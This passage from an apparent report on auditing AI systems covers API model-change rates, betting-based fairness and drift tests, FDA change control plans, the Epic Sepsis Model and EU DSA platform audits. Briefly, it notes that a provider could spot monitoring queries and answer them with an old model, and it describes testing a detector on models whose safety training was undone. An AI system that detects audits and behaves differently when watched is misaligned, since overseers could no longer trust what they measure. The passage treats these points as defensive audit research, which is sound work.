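Two changes a year is within the range researchers have measured. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which customers reach a model. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next words or word fragments. They counted a lasting shift in those probabilities as a suspected change, and found 37, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at the provider Fireworks and zero at OpenAI, although the monitoring overlapped with only the first few months of the year between Facchini's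 first two audits.

Most endpoints don't return probabilities. For these, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for inputs where two answers are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model changes which answer is more likely. They monitored 53 mostly cheap endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year. One change matched an entry in Together AI's changelog that recorded the company redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

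| Changes per year | Yearly audit | Half-yearly audit | Quarterly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (first study) | 67% | 81% | 90% |
| 2 (illustration) | 43% | 63% | 79% |
| 2.4 (second study) | 38% | 58% | 75% |

The percentages show how often the audited version would still be the one in use. They understate how long an audit's conclusions hold if those conclusions survive small changes, as the elite premium in gpt-4.1 largely did, and overstate it if the users change, which neither study could detect. Real changes may also come in bursts, which would make the formula less accurate.

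### Weekly checks and false alarms

If more frequent audits are better, a company might simply run a fairness test every week. With ordinary statistics this goes wrong quickly. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing is wrong. For 52 independent weekly tests, again as an illustration, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93

So a company with a perfectly fair system would have a 93% chance of a false alarm within the year, and after a few of these its staff would probably stop investigating. The company could divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each uses a significance level of about 0.1%, but this makes each test much less sensitive and requires deciding in advance how many tests to run. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps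 checking an ordinary test as data come in, with no end date, is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

A better method treats the audit as a series of bets. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a sceptic who starts with €1 of play money and bets that the system is unfair. For the lender, an auditor could take the decisions in pairs of one man and one woman, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The sceptic chooses a stake before seeing each pair, and the wealth then changes as follows:

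new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result))

With a stake of 0.2, the sceptic's wealth grows by 20% when the lender approves only the man, shrinks by 20% when it approves only the woman, and stays the same when both get the same answer. If the lender approves men and women at equal rates, gains and losses are equally likely and the sceptic's average wealth stays at €1. If the lender favours men, the sceptic's wealth tends to grow, and the auditor raises the alarm when it reaches €20.

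The limit is €20 because 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with €1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching €20, since a higher chance would push the average above €1. This is true however long the game lasts, so the method is suitable for monitoring. The auditor can look every week or after every loan and stop at any time, and the total chance of a false alarm remains at most 5%.

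The method still needs a lot of data when the gap is small. If the lender approved 62% of men and 53% of women, a sceptic with a stake of 0.2 would typically need about 370 pairs to reach €20. If the gap were four points, they would need about 1,800 pairs even with the best stake. A large bank might see 370 pairs in a day, but a small employer could wait years. Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts the stake to earlier results and allows bets that the system favours women.

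The lender also allows a gap of up to five points, so a four-point gap shouldn't trigger an alarm. Chugg and colleagues describe a version of the test that accepts differences below a chosen limit. Results close to such a limit can remain ambiguous, as *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports from experiments with a related method.

The same kind of bet can show whether a model has drifted from the version an auditor approved. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give both versions the same prompts and score the answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network then bets that the two sets of scores differ. They tested this on three models whose safety training they had deliberately undone. The test caught almost 80% of even the least altered copies of one model within 2,000 answers, and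 false alarms stayed below 5%. However, the auditor needs access to the old version or a large stock of its answers, and a provider that has retired the model may offer neither.

Some evaluations need an expert to read every answer, so testing thousands of cases is impractical. Zhou and colleagues developed betting tests for auditors who choose each new case based on earlier results. These tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. They warn that if the auditor is bad at finding weaknesses, passing such a test is weak evidence about the system as a whole.

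### Calendar dates or events

An audit on a fixed schedule is easy to plan and hard to avoid but, as in New York, the model may change the day after the audit. An audit triggered by an event happens when it is needed, but only if somebody notices the event.

To compare fixed-date audits with audits triggered by announcements, suppose again that there are two changes a year, that the provider announces one of them on average, and that the company repeats the audit immediately after each announcement. If the company relies on announcements alone, its latest audit describes the current system 50% of the time. Adding one audit on a fixed date each year raises this to about 72%. That makes two audits a year on average, whereas two audits on fixed dates would give only 63%. If the provider announced every change, audits triggered by announcements would be enough on their own, except for drift among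 the users.

Cheap monitoring can partly compensate when providers don't announce model changes. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, asking a model for a single word fragment every hour costs about 14 cents a year. They suggest using such checks to prompt a deeper investigation. A company could rerun its fairness test when the model's output probabilities shift, and call in human auditors if the result falls outside the limits it has set. The check cannot distinguish a harmless hardware upgrade from a new model, and a provider could in principle recognise the test queries and answer them with the old model.

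Scheduled audits are still needed for changes that no trigger covers, but a year is an arbitrary interval. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes basing the interval on how quickly the relevant kind of evidence has gone out of date in the past, and Brundage and colleagues would base it on how quickly what auditors are examining changes.

Not every change calls for a full audit. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, includes a register that lists each piece of evidence with its date, its review date, and the components it depends on, such as the model, the prompt or the data. When a component changes, the register shows which evidence is affected and whether someone should review it or repeat the test. If the hotel in New York kept such a register, a new model would require a new bias test, while a new colour scheme on the application page would only need to be recorded.

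### Expiry rules in aviation

Aviation has long had rules of this kind. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft software. Engineers can reuse an approved tool if nothing about the tool or its use has changed. To use it in a different environment, they have to demonstrate that the environment is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself has changed, it needs a new approval, limited to the parts that an analysis shows the change could affect.

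The important feature of aviation approvals is that they lapse after a change unless the applicant shows that they still hold. In most uses of AI, people keep relying on an old approval until something goes wrong.

Zietsman distinguishes expiry on a date, after an event, and when an assumption stops being true. The third kind comes from work on a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose safety case assumes, among other things, that its sensors are perfect. If they are not, the safety case fails, even if nobody has changed the software. The lender's pass also depended on an assumption, that few applicants had irregular incomes. Assumptions are the hardest of the three to monitor, and Zietsman regards this kind of expiry as a subject for further research.

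Documents about AI rarely include such a condition. Zietsman examined 34 files of instructions for AI systems and found none that stated when it should lapse. These were working instructions, not audit reports, and Zietsman designed the scoring method. But it is easy to check whether a file has an expiry condition, and all five AI models that scored the files agreed that none did.

The aviation rule would be difficult to apply to a rented language model. An aircraft manufacturer knows when it has changed a tool, but a fund that uses gpt-4.1 may not know that anything has changed, so it could hardly prove that its audit still applies. The audit would lapse more often than necessary. That would be expensive, but it would give the fund a strong reason to choose a provider that discloses its changes.

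## Medical devices whose future changes are approved in advance

American makers of AI medical devices can get changes approved before making them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, normally expects a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its software twice a year would have to keep applying. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then release the updates without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

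The EU AI Act also exempts changes that a provider has described in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. The FDA has published dozens of pages on the subject.

### The law and the guidance

The FDA suggested such plans in a discussion paper in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, the FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't rely on later changes to make it so. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the company to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

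The law also limits which version of a device competitors can compare their own products with. To enter the American market by the 510(k) route, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an older one. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025 took this route. A competitor has to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not one the maker later updated under a plan. Otherwise, a series of updates the FDA never examined could become the benchmark for other products.

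The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Plans are optional and the guidance is not binding. But if a company departs from an approved plan, the FDA says the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

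### A plan for a new scanner

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The company trained the software on images from two makes of scanner. It expects many hospitals to buy a third make, which produces sharper images, so it submits a plan with its original application.

The plan begins with a description of modifications. The company will retrain the software on scans from the third make, and the software will still look for the same condition in the same kinds of patients. Engineers will make the update by hand, at most twice a year, and every hospital will get the same version. The FDA asks for these details because some software updates itself or adapts to each hospital. The agency names new makes of scanner and retraining to improve accuracy as suitable changes, and recommends that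 a plan contain only a few specific changes that the company can test.

The next part is the modification protocol, which covers data, retraining, testing and release. The company will collect 3,000 scans from the new scanners for training. It will also assemble a test set of 600 scans, 200 of them showing bleeding, from five other hospitals. Two radiologists will decide which scans show bleeding, and a third will settle disagreements. The engineers who train the software will have no access to the test set.

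The protocol also sets the scores an update needs to pass. On the new scanners, the software must find at least 92% of the bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of the other scans. On the old scanners, it may score at most two percentage points below the original version and at most two below the latest version. The FDA recommends both comparisons. If the company compared each update only with the previous version, four updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and the software would end up six points worse than the version the FDA approved.

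In the first test, the retrained software finds 178 of the 200 bleeds, or 89%, and fails. The FDA wants the protocol to state that the company will record such a failure and not release the update. It allows another test only if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. The engineers discover that a copying error damaged 15 of the files. With the files restored, the software finds 188 bleeds, or 94%, and passes.

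The rule on repeat tests matters because software can pass by luck. A version that finds 90% of bleeds in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of finding at least 184 out of 200. If the company built five such versions and tested each on fresh scans, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one would pass. If the company reused the same scans, its engineers would gradually learn what is in the test set. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this.

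For the release, the company plans to tell hospitals what has changed, revise the label and monitor the software in use. Every month, it will compare the software's results with the radiologists' final reports. If the software has found fewer than 88 of the last 100 confirmed bleeds on the new scanners, the company will restore the previous version. That version can't read images from the new scanners, so radiologists will have to sort those scans without help until the company fixes the problem.

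The last part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The benefit here is that radiologists at hospitals with the new scanners will see urgent cases sooner. One risk is that training on sharper images makes the software worse at reading older ones, which the comparison on old scanners should reveal. Another is that the new training data include few poor patients, because mainly wealthy hospitals buy the new scanners. The company therefore needs to report results for different groups of patients as well as the average.

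If the company later wants the software to detect tumours too, it has to apply again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), a webinar by FDA staff, describes a similar limit for a system that highlights possible cancers with the help of an imaging drug. The plan allowed the maker to retrain the system to work 20% faster, because accuracy stayed the same. But the maker had to apply again to use the system with a different dose of the drug, a change the plan did not mention.

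Companies have also used such plans to update devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

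In effect, the FDA audits the test in advance and the company then carries it out. The agency does not intend to review each update, although the company has to summarise the updates in its next application. This is stricter than the AI Act's procedure, under which the lender writes the description of its own future changes and judges whether that description is good enough. But an FDA reviewer who approves a plan cannot see whether the engineers later keep away from the test set.

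### Few companies use the plans

Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Only 72% of these plans had public information covering the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users.

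The researchers call the low number a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what held companies back. One explanation is that most companies seldom change their models. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, makers generally lock their AI devices after a regulator authorises them. Locking a model avoids the risk of a bad update, but its accuracy can still decline as scanners, patients and medical practice change.

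### The Epic Sepsis Model

A model can also perform badly at a hospital from the first day. The best-known example, which is unrelated to change control plans, is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released it in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

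Researchers at the University of Michigan then used their own hospital's records to compare the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

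The model's AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.63. This means that, given one randomly chosen stay with sepsis and one without, the model had a 63% chance of giving the stay with sepsis the higher score. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues called the result substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. MedCity News (2021) says the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, a common misreading of an AUC. It also reports that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients, yet identified only 7% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed.

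Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. Billing codes don't show precisely whether a patient had sepsis or when it began, and a doctor needs the warning before it begins. A shared standard would have helped, because two auditors who define sepsis differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

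Even with a better definition, no single figure would have been correct for every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The old version kept running in the background for comparison. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests at three sites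 had found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were realistic.

The new version still performed very differently from one health system to another:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
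| Flagged visits that did involve sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The threshold is the score above which the software raises an alert. No standard could prescribe one threshold that suited both Michigan and Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

The bottom row shows how much work the alerts create. Out of 1,000 Michigan visits that the researchers could analyse, about 41 involved sepsis. With the threshold at 14, the software flagged about 25 of these and about 163 visits without sepsis, so only 13% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. These figures leave out some of the hardest cases. The software gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases had developed by then without one.

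Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated cases and have more sepsis that develops in hospital. The researchers also warn that the results may overstate how well the model performs. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, which were part of their definition of sepsis, so the software could help create the cases it seems to predict. This is less of a worry because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. The study did not measure whether the software saved lives.

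Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the improved version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The Michigan study, an outside test, had found serious weaknesses in the old version four years earlier.

### Why hospitals need to run their own checks

The four-system study is strong evidence for testing AI where people will use it. All four health systems used software from the same company and had adjusted it to their own patients, yet each needed a different threshold and got a different share of false alarms. A certificate based on average performance would have been inaccurate for Michigan. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients and note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

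A hospital that doesn't yet depend on such software could run it for a few months without showing anyone the alerts, and compare the scores with what happened to the patients. It could then choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than its nurses could handle, and repeat the comparison after each update.

This is harder for small hospitals. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, a hospital needs about 4,500 visits to see 100 cases. MetroHealth has that many in a few weeks, but a rural hospital with 3,000 visits a year would need 18 months. Small hospitals could pool their data with others that treat similar patients, although pooling can hide a problem at one of them, as with the hiring audits in New York. Small hospitals also have fewer statisticians, so it makes sense to split the work. The developer could supply the software for the check, and the hospital could supply the data.

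### Recalls and missing evidence

Recalls of AI devices are uncommon. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 FDA-cleared devices in which about 40 (5.8%) were eventually recalled, mostly because of software defects. It also reports that about 5% of AI devices had any adverse event report after going on sale.

These low figures could mean that the devices are safe, or that nobody notices when they go wrong. The second explanation is plausible because researchers have studied the devices in use so little. Fewer than 1% of the 691 devices had evidence on patients' health outcomes. The medical reference service epocrates describes a separate census of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them from then on, and only 12 had published results in a peer-reviewed journal. This count somewhat understates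 the evidence, since it would leave out a study of past records like Michigan's in 2021.

Adverse event reports are also badly suited to detecting drift, like the incident reports under the AI Act. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance because such a decline is not a reportable event. If the brain-scan software slowly got worse, each additional missed bleed would look like an ordinary error.

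### The FDA's work on performance in use

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on managing AI devices throughout their lives. *FDA Perspective*, a presentation by an FDA official (Guerrieri, 2025), summarises its advice on monitoring. Companies should have a plan for detecting and responding to changes in the data that a device receives, because these changes can make the device less accurate in ways that are hard to notice.

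The agency also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments due by 1 December 2025. It asked which measures and data sources to use, what should trigger a response, and how to account for the way clinicians work with the software. The agency was asking these basic questions three decades after it authorised its first AI device, in 1995. By June 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500, according to *AEGIS*.

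Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality management rules have incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for medical device makers, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* reports. Companies that sell in several countries can now follow much the same procedures in each. But like the management standards for AI, ISO 13485 covers how a company works, not how accurate its software is at a particular hospital. According to *AEGIS*, current frameworks still have no systematic way of responding when an algorithm's performance drifts.

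### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan covers only the changes that a company can foresee. The European Union is considering similar plans in a reform of its medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that makers of innovative AI devices often can't predict their changes when they apply. The brain-scan company, for example, might learn two years later about a much better kind of model. If its plan doesn't mention that kind of model, the company will probably have to apply again, and patients will have to wait for the improvement.

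This limit is mostly sensible. If nobody foresaw a change, nobody has designed a test for it, so the regulator has good reason to review it. The company can also apply to amend its plan. A more serious weakness is that many unforeseen changes happen outside the device. A plan can name data drift as a reason to retrain, but if a hospital starts scanning sicker patients, somebody there has to notice that the software is missing more bleeds.

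The objection is stronger for chatbots. If the hospital with the triage chatbot wanted a plan that let it move to the next version of the language model it rents, it would have to describe how the chatbot will change before the developer has built the new model. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks* stresses that a plan does not give a device unrestricted permission to learn on its own, take on new uses or replace its model. Guerrieri raises the same difficulty for mental health devices that use generative AI, asking how specific a plan can be "given the nature of the technology" and what limits automatic updates would need.

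The answer probably depends on how narrow the chatbot's job is. If it only rewrites radiology reports in plain language, the company could keep 500 reports as a test set, have doctors count the errors and omissions, and switch models only if the new one makes no more than the old one. That is close to the scanner example. A therapy chatbot is much harder to test this way, because users can bring up almost anything and a fixed set of test conversations covers very little of that range. In both cases the company would also need a model that stays the same between tests, such as a downloaded one.

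Advance approval of changes does not fit a general-purpose chatbot, because the FDA requires every change in a plan to keep the device within its intended use, and people use the same chatbot to ask about chest pain, write a cover letter and plan a holiday.

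## Yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

A platform such as YouTube changes too often and has too many uses for a regulator to approve its changes in advance. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union lets the largest platforms make changes without prior approval and has outside auditors review each year afterwards. The audits cover recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which videos, posts or products each person sees. This is the largest current scheme of compulsory, repeated, outside audits of algorithms. Since November 2024, the platforms have published two rounds of audit reports and part of a third.

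### What Article 37 requires

The audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify. It named the first 19 in April 2023, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon, Wikipedia and Google Search, and has added others since. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

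Article 37 requires the auditor to check every duty in the Act's third chapter, along with any voluntary codes the platform has signed. Some duties are simple, such as publishing a contact address. Article 27 requires a platform to explain in plain language what its recommender system takes into account, and Article 38 requires it to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The broadest duties are in Articles 34 and 35. Each year, the platform must identify the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children, and take effective measures against them.

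The platform chooses and pays its auditor, within limits described in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026). The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months. It also must not accept a fee that depends on the audit's result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It must have expertise in risk management and the relevant technology. The platform must give the auditor the data and access to premises it needs.

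The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets the detailed rules. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning they are confident enough to state that the platform complied. "Limited assurance", a weaker grade common in corporate reporting, would only require them to state that they had found no sign of a breach. Auditors must also estimate three risks, listed in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024): that a service of this kind breaks the rules (inherent risk), that the platform's own checks miss the breach (control risk), and that the auditor misses it too (detection risk).

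For each duty, the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform has a month to reply in an "audit implementation report". It must accept each recommendation or explain its refusal and say what it will do instead. The platform must publish the audit and its reply within about three months, so any refusal becomes public, which New York does not require of employers.

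### X and its two auditors

X, formerly Twitter, sent the European Commission its first risk assessment on 14 September 2023, 17 days late, according to *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). In its next assessment, X (2024) said that it had examined its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data, as Article 34 requires.

FTI Consulting (2024) audited X between 17 March and 26 August 2024. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of risks in all four areas. X told the auditors that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the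 posts up created risks.

In its reply to the audit, the *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X agreed to correct a web page but refused to change how it enforces its rules. FTI had found that a "Contact us" link led authorities to a page without the right form, and asked X to correct the page in all the member states' languages. X corrected it, listed seven languages, and said its compliance was "immediately observable". FTI had also seen too little evidence that X enforced its rules objectively, because accounts with many followers or certain checkmarks had privileges. X replied that context matters and that posts from popular accounts need faster moderation because they spread further.

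X carried out none of FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X argued that the law was unclear, that the Commission was already investigating, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI.

X then hired another auditor, BDO, for the second year. BDO gave no opinion on the duties that the Commission was investigating, so readers of the 2025 audit cannot tell whether X had closed the gaps FTI found. BDO also did not check X's latest implementation report, according to its audit report for X (2025). Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, but X could expect this result because BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms that had advised its members to withhold such opinions. The Commission could fix this by requiring every new auditor to report on the findings its predecessor left open.

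### Counting the opinions

Three of the four largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, performed 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI audited X, and a specialist firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Of the 19 platforms that have been audited twice, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

KPMG, itself one of the auditors, published the fullest count of the results in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Between the first round and the second, the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The overall verdicts were much harsher, because failing one duty is normally enough for a negative verdict on the whole platform. In the second round, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall verdict. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive verdict, Snapchat received a positive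 verdict with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall verdict.

The improvement between rounds is less certain than it looks. KPMG's percentages leave out every duty on which the auditor gave no opinion. When BDO gave no opinion on duties that FTI had judged negatively, the average improved whether or not X had changed anything. The second round also included four platforms that nobody had audited before.

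Wikipedia's share of negative opinions rose from zero to 23%, the highest of any platform, with the same auditor. Part of the rise may be an artefact of the counting method. The auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every duty within the article, so one fault could count several times.

Zornetta also counted the first round's results. In Zornetta's main table, auditors found non-compliance in 39 of the 1,195 cases where they reached a verdict, or about 3%, compared with 11% in KPMG's count. At least some of the difference comes from how Zornetta and KPMG classified the auditors' opinions. Zornetta lists no partly compliant findings for X, though X's reply includes six "positive with comments" opinions on three of the Act's articles alone. Zornetta's tables are also inconsistent about Zalando, with one listing a failed duty and another listing no failures.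 Since two careful counts of the same 19 reports can differ this much, a change of a few percentage points from one year to the next is weak evidence that compliance has changed.

The results for particular duties are more informative. KPMG's figures for the second round, rounded, include these:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the recommender system | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
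| Offer recommendations without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Give researchers access to public data | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |
| Promptly tell people who report content what was decided, and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were most willing to fail platforms on the duty to reply to reports, which they can check by sampling reports and seeing whether replies arrived. They mostly added comments on systemic risk, the most important and least defined duty. Albert found that in the first round these comments were usually requests for clearer policies or better documentation.

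Audits have still found faults. In the first round, according to Zornetta, auditors found material inaccuracies in the transparency reports of nearly all the platforms. Fewer platforms failed on those reports in the second round. One platform received a negative opinion for features that can manipulate users, including endless scrolling. Booking.com met 33 of the 80 duties that applied to it in the first round, and its auditor could not reach a conclusion on another 30.

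But better compliance with the paperwork doesn't mean platforms understand their risks better. The civil liberties organisation Liberties compared platforms' risk reports from the first two rounds and found no meaningful change in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate.

### Silence during investigations

In the first round of audits, EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them. These included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect minors. KPMG gave no opinion on six of TikTok's duties for the same reason.

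The auditors say the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. EY wrote that it could not be sure enough to form an opinion because the investigations might present "potentially significant contrary evidence". Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued or disciplined if the Commission later contradicts them.

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), the judge and legal scholar Daniel Holznagel rejects the official reason. He points out that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that EY itself reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, had cooperated fully. FTI faced the same situation at X and still gave its opinions.

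Reasonable assurance is hard to claim while a regulator may have evidence to the contrary, but that only justifies withholding a conclusion. EY could have tested how Facebook protects minors and published its findings without concluding whether Facebook complied. Currently, a Commission investigation can reduce what the public learns from an audit about the duties a platform is already suspected of breaching.

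### Criteria from the companies under audit

The Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner and to suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. It doesn't specify a time limit for complaints or how many posts count as frequent. Auditors can't test either duty without these thresholds, and no agreed standard set them when the audits began.

Holznagel found that, in its audit of Facebook, EY copied the wording of the law as its criterion and added "Management's definition" where one existed. Meta had defined "timely" as within 72 hours and "frequently" as seven violations in a year, which would lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case in which EY interpreted the law itself or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

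Similarly, Google stated in the first audit of YouTube that its management was responsible for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks". A year later, Google (2025) used almost identical words in the audit report for its app store.

Suppose one platform defines a "timely" response to a complaint as one within 72 hours, and answers nearly all complaints within 60. Another sets a limit of 24 hours and usually takes 30. An auditor who uses each company's own definition will pass the first and fail the second, although the second answers twice as fast. A company that notices this will relax its definition.

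Auditors can also assess the same duty differently without being influenced by the companies. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors assessed eight platforms popular with influencers on their duty to let influencers label paid posts as advertising. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors apparently interpreted the duty differently and checked it with different degrees of rigour.

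This weakens the results on recommender systems most. No platform received a negative opinion on them in the second round, but Articles 27 and 38 cover explanations and choices, not the algorithm's effects on people. For YouTube's first audit, EY compared the recommender system's documentation and code with what YouTube tells users about it, and found that they matched. It also said it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn.

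EY gave little scrutiny even to the choices Facebook offered users over their recommendations. Campaign groups had complained that when users switched to recommendations without profiling, the setting didn't last. EY didn't mention this problem, which a tester with a phone could have found in a few minutes. Holznagel thinks this is because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

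The DSA's audits started on time without any standards, whereas the AI Act's main duties are still on hold until standards are ready. The public can now read dozens of DSA audit reports, but they are hard to compare, and a "positive" opinion may only mean that a company met its own target.

### How auditors and the Commission answer

The auditors blame the rules. Before the delegated regulation was final, the European Contact Group told the Commission that the draft lacked the benchmarks auditors would need. Zornetta largely agrees, and argues that reasonable assurance is practically impossible to reach without shared benchmarks. Under the delegated regulation, auditors must also define their criteria using information from the platform, including the "benchmarks used by the audited provider". An accounting firm could fairly read this as permission to use Meta's 72 hours as a benchmark.

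Holznagel takes a narrower view. He argues that an auditor may use a company's units of measurement but not its interpretation of the law, because Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the Act itself. Different auditors would then interpret the Act differently, which Holznagel welcomes because their disagreements would help regulators and courts work out what the law should mean. This is a good argument while a law is new, but it is less attractive for a platform that fails an audit in 2026 for something its competitor's auditor accepts. Someone will eventually have to decide which interpretation is correct.

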